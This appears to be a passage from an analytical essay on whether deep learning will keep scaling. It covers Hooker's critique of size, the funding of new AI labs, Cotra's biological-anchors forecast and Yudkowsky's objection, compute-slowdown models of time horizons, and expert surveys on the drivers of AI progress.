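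Astra's success in these games does not settle the argument about continuous learning. A model can use a record of earlier play to get through one game without changing its parameters, but that doesn't show it could build up expertise over years. The games also have clear rules and can be won, unlike much of the work people do. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, even though OpenAI says the model has saturated the test.

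### Falling returns to size

Sara Hooker, who introduced the idea of the hardware lottery, points out in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that smaller models now often outperform much larger ones. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. Dubach reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker found the same pattern across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. Hooker attributes much of recent progress to techniques that add little training compute, including fine-tuning, distillation and step-by-step reasoning.

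These comparisons are good evidence that model size alone is a poor guide to performance. They are weaker evidence that training compute is a poor guide, because a small model can train on much more text. The table uses the developers' published figures and the 6·N·D approximation for training compute.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9×10^23 FLOP |
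| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8×10^24 FLOP |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2×10^23 FLOP |

Llama 3 8B is far smaller than BLOOM but used almost twice as much training compute. Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B and used about five times as much compute. Better methods and data must explain Llama 3 8B's advantage over Falcon, but the two models differ much less in compute than their sizes suggest.

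Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* attributes the trend towards smaller models to distillation and to longer training of models that are cheap to run. Longer training uses more compute even if the model stays the same size. Llama 3 70B, for example, was trained with more compute than Llama 2 70B. Training compute may therefore still be growing even as released models get smaller.

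Hooker also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only the loss in pre-training, not performance on useful tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing data and found that performance on downstream tasks improved predictably in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the pattern. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) likewise cites a survey that found that scaling estimates are hard to reproduce and that estimates from small models are unreliable.

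Unpredictable improvement is a serious problem for a company planning an expensive training run, but it doesn't mean that improvement has stopped. Models may show no gain on a task across several sizes and then improve abruptly at a larger one. Scaling laws are also observations, like Moore's law, and might stop holding (commentary in Fortune, 2025), though this gives no indication of when.

Hooker makes stronger claims in interviews. In *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans* (The Indian Express, 2026), she said that scaling laws "are broken now" and that transformers no longer gain from scale. In *Firms need to move to adaptive, energy-efficient AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026), she said that leading companies no longer get triple or quadruple the performance from more compute.

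Under the scaling law, each further cut in loss takes much more compute than the last. But even small reductions in loss can bring useful new abilities. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* concludes that scaling has clearly worked, citing GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2 in writing.

Public evidence also doesn't show that progress has stopped. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index was still rising steadily in September 2026. Much of that progress involved reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so the rise doesn't refute a narrower version of Hooker's claim, that enlarging pre-trained transformers has become a less attractive way to spend money. Leading companies don't publish the size and training compute of their models, so outsiders can't test that version well.

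Hooker's company, Adaption Labs, wants models to learn from use and devote less compute to easy requests. It is exploring "gradient-free learning". According to Exame's *Ex-executiva criou uma startup que já levantou US$ 50 mi*, the methods work while a model answers and leave its main parameters unchanged. One combines small add-on networks trained for particular tasks, and another adjusts the probabilities of possible responses. Both still use deep learning and can build on existing language models.

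### What the new laboratories have produced

Investors have put billions of dollars into these alternatives. The table includes funding announced by early October 2026 and shows separately how each company's approach differs from language models and how, if at all, it departs from deep learning.

| Laboratory | Approach | Relation to current methods | Reported funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | Reinforcement learning without human data | Leaves language models, keeps deep learning | Over $1 billion |
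| AMI Labs (LeCun) | Predictive world models | Leaves language models, keeps deep learning | Over $1 billion |
| World Labs (Li) | Models of three-dimensional scenes | Leaves language models, keeps deep learning | $1 billion |
| Odyssey (Cameron) | Generative world models | Leaves language models, keeps deep learning | $310 million |
| Adaption Labs (Hooker) | Models that adapt during use | Keeps both, changes learning after training | $50 million |
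| Unreasonable Labs (Cao) | Language models with symbolic reasoning | Keeps both, adds a symbolic system | $13.5 million |

These sums total about $3.4 billion. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than that on capital projects every two days in the third quarter of 2026. The new laboratories can afford substantial experiments, but they cannot yet afford to train models at the scale of the largest companies.

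Their results so far are limited. World Labs has released Marble, which creates scenes that users can explore. Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* reports that Michael Rabbat, a co-founder of AMI Labs, said the company was still in its research phase and gave no product plans or timetable. Ineffable Intelligence has no product either. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors value the company at $5 billion and that it plans to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems.

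Those methods also need a lot of compute. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) describes the company's agreement to use Nvidia's latest chips. Silver's approach may reduce the need for human data, but it would probably not end the competition for hardware. These companies are only months old, so their lack of products is weak evidence against them. Their high valuations reflect investors' hopes more than technical progress.

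### The case for persistence

In the strongest version of the case for deep learning, intelligence results from scale. *Scaling Hypothesis* describes it as "just" simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences on a very large scale. The human brain provides some support for this case. Astral Codex Ten argues that future AGI will very likely use neural networks because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning because it seems a reasonable way to reproduce the brain's learning on a computer.

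The brain proves that some network of neurons can learn a wide range of skills with modest amounts of data and energy, but not that an artificial network trained by current methods can do the same. Byrnes also starts from the brain and concludes that language models can't, because he thinks the brain uses a different learning algorithm. People are also born with useful tendencies that evolved. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, suggests that people may be especially good at learning what matters in the human world, not at learning everything.

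Researchers have also long combined deep learning with rival ideas. AlphaZero combined neural networks with search, and AlphaProof combined them with a formal system that checks proofs. Developers now connect language models to programming tools, which perform exact calculations that the models might get wrong. Dubach treats these tools as evidence that companies are returning to symbolic methods, but they are also evidence that companies can add those methods without giving up neural networks.

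This flexibility makes deep learning more likely to persist, but if every successful hybrid counts as deep learning, no result could show that it had reached its limit. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) identifies a similar problem. It distinguishes the weak claim that error falls as a power of compute from the strong claim that new abilities emerge as error falls. The weak claim makes testable predictions, but the strong one doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when, so if an ability doesn't appear, supporters can always say it needs a larger model.

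Critics can also revise their claims about what deep learning cannot do, and several of their specific predictions have failed. In a 2022 podcast interview, LeCun argued that a language model trained only on text, however large, would never learn that pushing a table moves an object resting on it. Within about a year, chatbots could answer a question about this example correctly. The example may have been in their training data, and answering correctly is not the same as being able to move a table, but text contained more information about everyday physics than he had expected.

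Marcus suggested around the same time that understanding implied meaning might not improve with scale. A typical problem in the research he cited was to recognise that "I wore gloves" means "no" in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?" The researchers later found that GPT-4 matched the average person on their test when it reasoned step by step. Fine-tuning also made a large difference, so the improvement did not come from size alone.

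In the same essay, Marcus cited a calculation that mastering BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, by scaling would require more than a quarter of US annual electricity consumption, or an average of about 125 gigawatts over a year. At the end of 2025, all of OpenAI's data centres together drew about 1.9 gigawatts. By then, leading models did so well on a selection of BIG-bench's hardest tasks that researchers had replaced it with a more difficult set. The calculation failed because methods improved along with scale.

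These failures justify caution about claims that an ability is permanently out of reach. But they don't show that every alleged limit will disappear, because limits that models have overcome are easier to collect than limits nobody has tested properly. Continuous learning, efficient use of data and reliable planning in the physical world remain difficult. Users' enthusiasm doesn't settle the question either. New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026) quotes the researcher Samuel Albanie's observation that formerly sceptical colleagues began using these systems in 2025, but people can find a tool useful without believing it will lead to AGI.

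The leading companies are preparing for more than one outcome. OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, to study new architectures. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might reach AGI with some further innovation, but sees about a 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, according to the publication Transformer. Such ideas could change how models learn, remember or plan without replacing neural networks.

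## How long-range forecasts weigh the three drivers

A forecast decades ahead needs growth rates for compute and for efficiency, and a view on whether deep learning will last. The best-known example is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* describes a version that could automate essentially all the human work involved in speeding up science and technology.

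### Biological anchors

Cotra treated compute as a key bottleneck. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, this replaces a vague question about AI progress with one about a quantity that people can measure. Her forecast has four main inputs:

- R, the training compute that a transformative model would require with the methods of 2020
- S, the number of dollars a developer will spend on the largest training run
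- P, the number of FLOP a dollar buys
- A, algorithmic efficiency relative to 2020

A developer can afford the training run once

S × P × A ≥ R

S, P and A all grow over time, so the forecast date is the year in which their product reaches R. Nobody knew R, so Cotra estimated it from biology. Some of her estimates started from the computation in a human brain and varied with whether the system must plan seconds, hours or years ahead. Another was the total computation in all animal brains over evolution. She took a weighted average of these estimates and reserved 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

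Errors in the anchors matter less than errors in the growth rates, even though the anchors look like the weakest part of the method. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), effective compute had to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude, and Cotra's assumptions imply that it grows about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold error in R moves the forecast date by ln(10)/ln(3.6), or 1.8 years, while an error in the growth rate compounds over all twelve orders of magnitude.

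### The efficiency assumption and later data

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months (an efficiency gain of about 68 per cent a year). She also had a second-hand summary of Grace's work on six domains, where halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months.

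She then chose a slower rate because researchers had worked directly on those narrow, well-defined problems, whereas nobody could measure progress towards a transformative model that did not yet exist. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Astral Codex Ten puts her assumption at about 30 per cent a year, close to the slow end of the range she had been given (a 36-month halving time, or 26 per cent a year).

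In 2025 John Crox compared Cotra's inputs with newer figures from Epoch AI. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices had held up well. But efficiency had grown about threefold a year, and training runs had become longer, which Cotra had not modelled. Together, these figures give 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute.

In a constant-rate calculation, which is not a rerun of Cotra's model, twelve orders of magnitude take about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Changing only the efficiency assumption, which Cotra had barely researched, from 1.3-fold to threefold raises growth to 8.3-fold and cuts the time to 13 years, which accounts for most of the difference.

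Astral Codex Ten blames the choice of AlexNet, an easy target on which progress looked slow. That explanation is plausible, but the threefold rate is also uncertain. Ho's estimate for all stages of training ranges from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, and Whitfill's criticism could lower the older estimates for language models below even Cotra's figure. Part of the threefold gain may also have depended on growing compute, which the formula treats as a separate factor.

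Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added the effect of AI on AI research, moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the result was 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that this matches current expectations, but agreement with other forecasts is a weak test of a forecast when the event has not happened yet.

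Some critics had seen the problem early. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue, and remarked in passing that the efficiency forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had used single values instead of ranges for quantities such as efficiency growth. With ranges, the model would have given more weight to early dates.

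Other forecasters doubted that enough compute would produce transformative AI. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave transformative AI a 3.75 per cent chance of arriving by 2070. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put the superforecasters' predictions of prices, spending and efficiency into Cotra's model and got about 35 per cent. Most of the gap must come from something other than those predictions, such as a higher estimate of the compute required or the belief that compute is not the main obstacle.

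### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole method. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) opens with an imaginary argument with the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* projected human-level AI for about 2010.

Yudkowsky mainly argues that R depends on the method. The amount of computation in a brain is weak evidence of how much an artificial system needs, because the two may work in very different ways. A new paradigm could reduce the requirement by a huge factor, and nobody could predict when from trends in chip prices or efficiency. Astral Codex Ten compares this to flight, since nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but people could by 1920.

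Byrnes's guess about brain-like learning quantifies the objection. If such an algorithm could reach human level with 2×10^22 FLOP, Grok 4's training run already used 25,000 times the compute needed. The date of human-level AI would then depend entirely on when somebody found the algorithm, not on further growth in compute.

Defenders of the report replied that Cotra had estimated when the methods of 2020 would become sufficient for transformative AI if researchers found nothing better. She never claimed that it would come from those methods, and a better method could only bring the date forward, so her median of 2052 is a rough upper limit. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply and argued that researchers who don't know how to build such a system might also need far more compute than biology used, so the estimate could be too early as well as too late. This is a fair objection to treating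 2052 as a limit, but it matters less when the model is used more modestly, to work out what follows if deep learning keeps improving with scale.

AI progress since 2020 has fit Cotra's view better on this point. Astral Codex Ten finds only two clear breaks in AI's long-run trends, in training compute around 2010 and in the length of tasks AI systems can complete, around 2024. The second coincided with reasoning models, which are still deep learning. But six years without a new paradigm is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, since even the Lindy estimate gives only about a one-in-four chance that deep learning will be replaced within five years.

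Yudkowsky also argued that transformative AI would come before the 2050s even if deep learning would take longer, because researchers would then look for a new paradigm. He had given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Most forecasts have since moved closer to his, but because of faster progress within deep learning rather than a new paradigm.

### What happens if compute slows

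Cotra's model adds efficiency as a trend separate from compute, whereas Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make it depend on compute. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. A one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability means the system succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person a month.

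Their model has two equations:

- time horizon = F(A·C)
- yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

C is training compute, E is experiment compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. F is an unspecified function that converts effective compute into a time horizon. The positive constant β sets how much harder improvements become to find as methods get better, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E.

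Suppose training and experiment compute also stay in proportion to each other. Then

growth of time horizon = γ·(1 + λ/β)·growth of compute

where γ is the percentage rise in time horizon from 1 per cent more training compute with unchanged methods. From 2019 to 2025, compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant exponential rates, which implies that γ was constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

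Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454, so ten times the training compute with the same methods makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. To check that γ is constant, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose methods hardly vary with size. A single slope fitted all 30 data points well (R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after correcting for how each model's compute was split between size and data). But the comparison covers only two families, Qwen's time horizons are inferred from other benchmarks, and the curve seems to flatten at the top.

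The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, then extends the growth rate from the final year of those projections. On this path, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
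| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability, if γ falls as compute grows | 7 years |

More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the horizon doubles every 7 months until 2028 and every 14 months after that, a milestone three doublings after the change arrives 21 months late, and one six doublings after it arrives 42 months late.

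The size of these delays depends on the assumption that experiment compute alone limits research. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI have grown 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50, which barely changes the forecast. But neither version includes AI systems that do research. If such systems can make up for scarce experiments, the delays could be much shorter. Whitfill and colleagues say that their model rules this out and would stop being accurate once it happened.

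METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted a milder slowdown from limits on compute, with more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss. It also predicted substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, well before they reached one month. The faster growth in time horizons since 2024 is another problem for a model that assumes one constant rate, although it doesn't show what would happen if growth in compute slowed.

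### How long a thousandfold gain takes

A simpler calculation shows how much depends on the link between compute and efficiency. A thousandfold rise in effective compute is about one and a half times the jump between successive GPT generations, measured on a logarithmic scale and counting only their hundredfold increases in training compute. If compute grows by a factor of c a year and efficiency by a factor of a, it takes

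ln(1,000)/ln(c × a) years

The rates in the table are illustrations, not forecasts. The 1.5-fold rate for compute is roughly the growth that remains once AI spending stops rising as a share of the economy.

| Training compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 2.6 |
| 1.5× | 3× | 4.6 |
| No growth | 3× | 6.3 |
| 1.5× | 1.3× | 10.3 |
| No growth | 1.3× | 26.3 |

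With no growth in compute, the wait is about 6 years if efficiency keeps improving at the same pace and about 26 years if it gains only 30 per cent a year. Which is more likely depends on how much of the measured progress in algorithms relied on growing compute. If researchers would have found equally valuable improvements on fixed hardware, the wait should be near 6 years. The longer wait is more plausible if most of the gains came from a few inventions that work better at scale, or if researchers need ever larger experiments to find new ones. Byrnes's estimate of progress in the core learning method since 2018 is also about 30 per cent a year.

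The equations of Whitfill and colleagues imply an even sharper slowdown if experiment compute stops growing. Efficiency continues to improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. With β = 1 and a starting rate of threefold a year, each year adds the same absolute amount, about 1.1 times the efficiency at the moment compute stopped growing, so a thousandfold gain would take some 900 years. The calculation assumes that no number of human or artificial researchers could compensate for the lack of new compute. The 900-year figure is less a prediction than an illustration of how strong that assumption is when extended far beyond a temporary slowdown.

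### What current forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed AI scenarios, treats AI's own contribution to research as central. According to Astral Codex Ten, its forecasters guessed that AI systems would need a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months before they could seriously speed up their own improvement. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a compute slowdown delays milestones of this kind by two to four years, or more at higher reliability. If both views are right, the pace of progress depends on whether AI reaches this threshold before compute slows. If it does, software progress might continue quickly without much more hardware. If it doesn't, the slowdown also postpones the automation that could have made up for it.

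In surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts' and superforecasters' answers to two questions imply that growth in AI time horizons will slow. In April 2026, the best AI model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours at 80 per cent reliability. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027. But the median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030, which would require each doubling after 2026 to take roughly two and a half to three years. The superforecasters' answers, 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2028, imply a milder slowdown.

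These are medians of separate answers, so they may not match any one person's expectations. Experts may also have allowed for unforeseen problems when they chose the later date. Most of the survey took place before METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results on 8 May, so some of these expectations may already be out of date. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median dates were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The medians alone don't show whether people expected limits on compute, slower algorithmic progress or the need for a new paradigm.

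Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, also give a distribution of dates for the arrival of AGI, not a rate of progress for each driver. Two users can choose the same year for different reasons, one expecting compute to keep growing and the other expecting a new paradigm to replace deep learning. When the combined date moves, it is hard to tell which assumption changed.

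### What researchers say about each input

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked researchers about the drivers directly in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). At least part of the survey was answered by 738 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, a response rate of 17 per cent. In each question, AI Impacts described a past with less of one input and asked, "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?"

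| Imagined change | Median reduction in progress |
|---|---|
| Hardware costs fell 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
| Half as much effort to increase the size and availability of training datasets over the past decade | 50% |
| Half as much progress in AI algorithms over the past decade | 50% |
| Half as much funding over the past decade | 35% |
| Half as much researcher effort over the past decade | 25% |

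In the hardware question, costs fall only about half as much on a logarithmic scale. These answers are estimates of what would have happened otherwise, so they should not add up to 100 per cent. The inputs also overlap, because funding pays for both researchers and hardware.

Even so, the numbers are surprisingly high. If progress were proportional to the logarithm of effective compute, and the drivers were independent, halving one driver would remove at most half of the progress, and that much only if the driver had produced all of it. Given the shares that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2014 to 2023, halving algorithmic progress would have removed about 21 per cent of the progress. Respondents may have thought that the drivers strongly depend on one another, for instance because cheap hardware makes new algorithms possible. They may also have had a different measure of progress in mind,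 or misunderstood the questions.

A larger survey in 2023 repeated the questions with 2,778 respondents, though each question went to only some of them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that cheaper hardware again came first, but algorithmic progress was now among the two inputs with the smallest effect. It concludes that the fairly even spread of answers counts against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver. The 2025 journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) moved these results to an appendix that omits this conclusion. Both versions warn that suspiciously many people answered 0 or 100 per cent, which suggests that some misread the questions.

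The same survey's date forecasts also varied greatly with the wording of the question. Researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the corresponding date for every occupation was 2116. The date for tasks had been 2060 in the 2022 survey. Doing every task should be at least nearly equivalent to doing every occupation, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain by any view about compute or algorithms.
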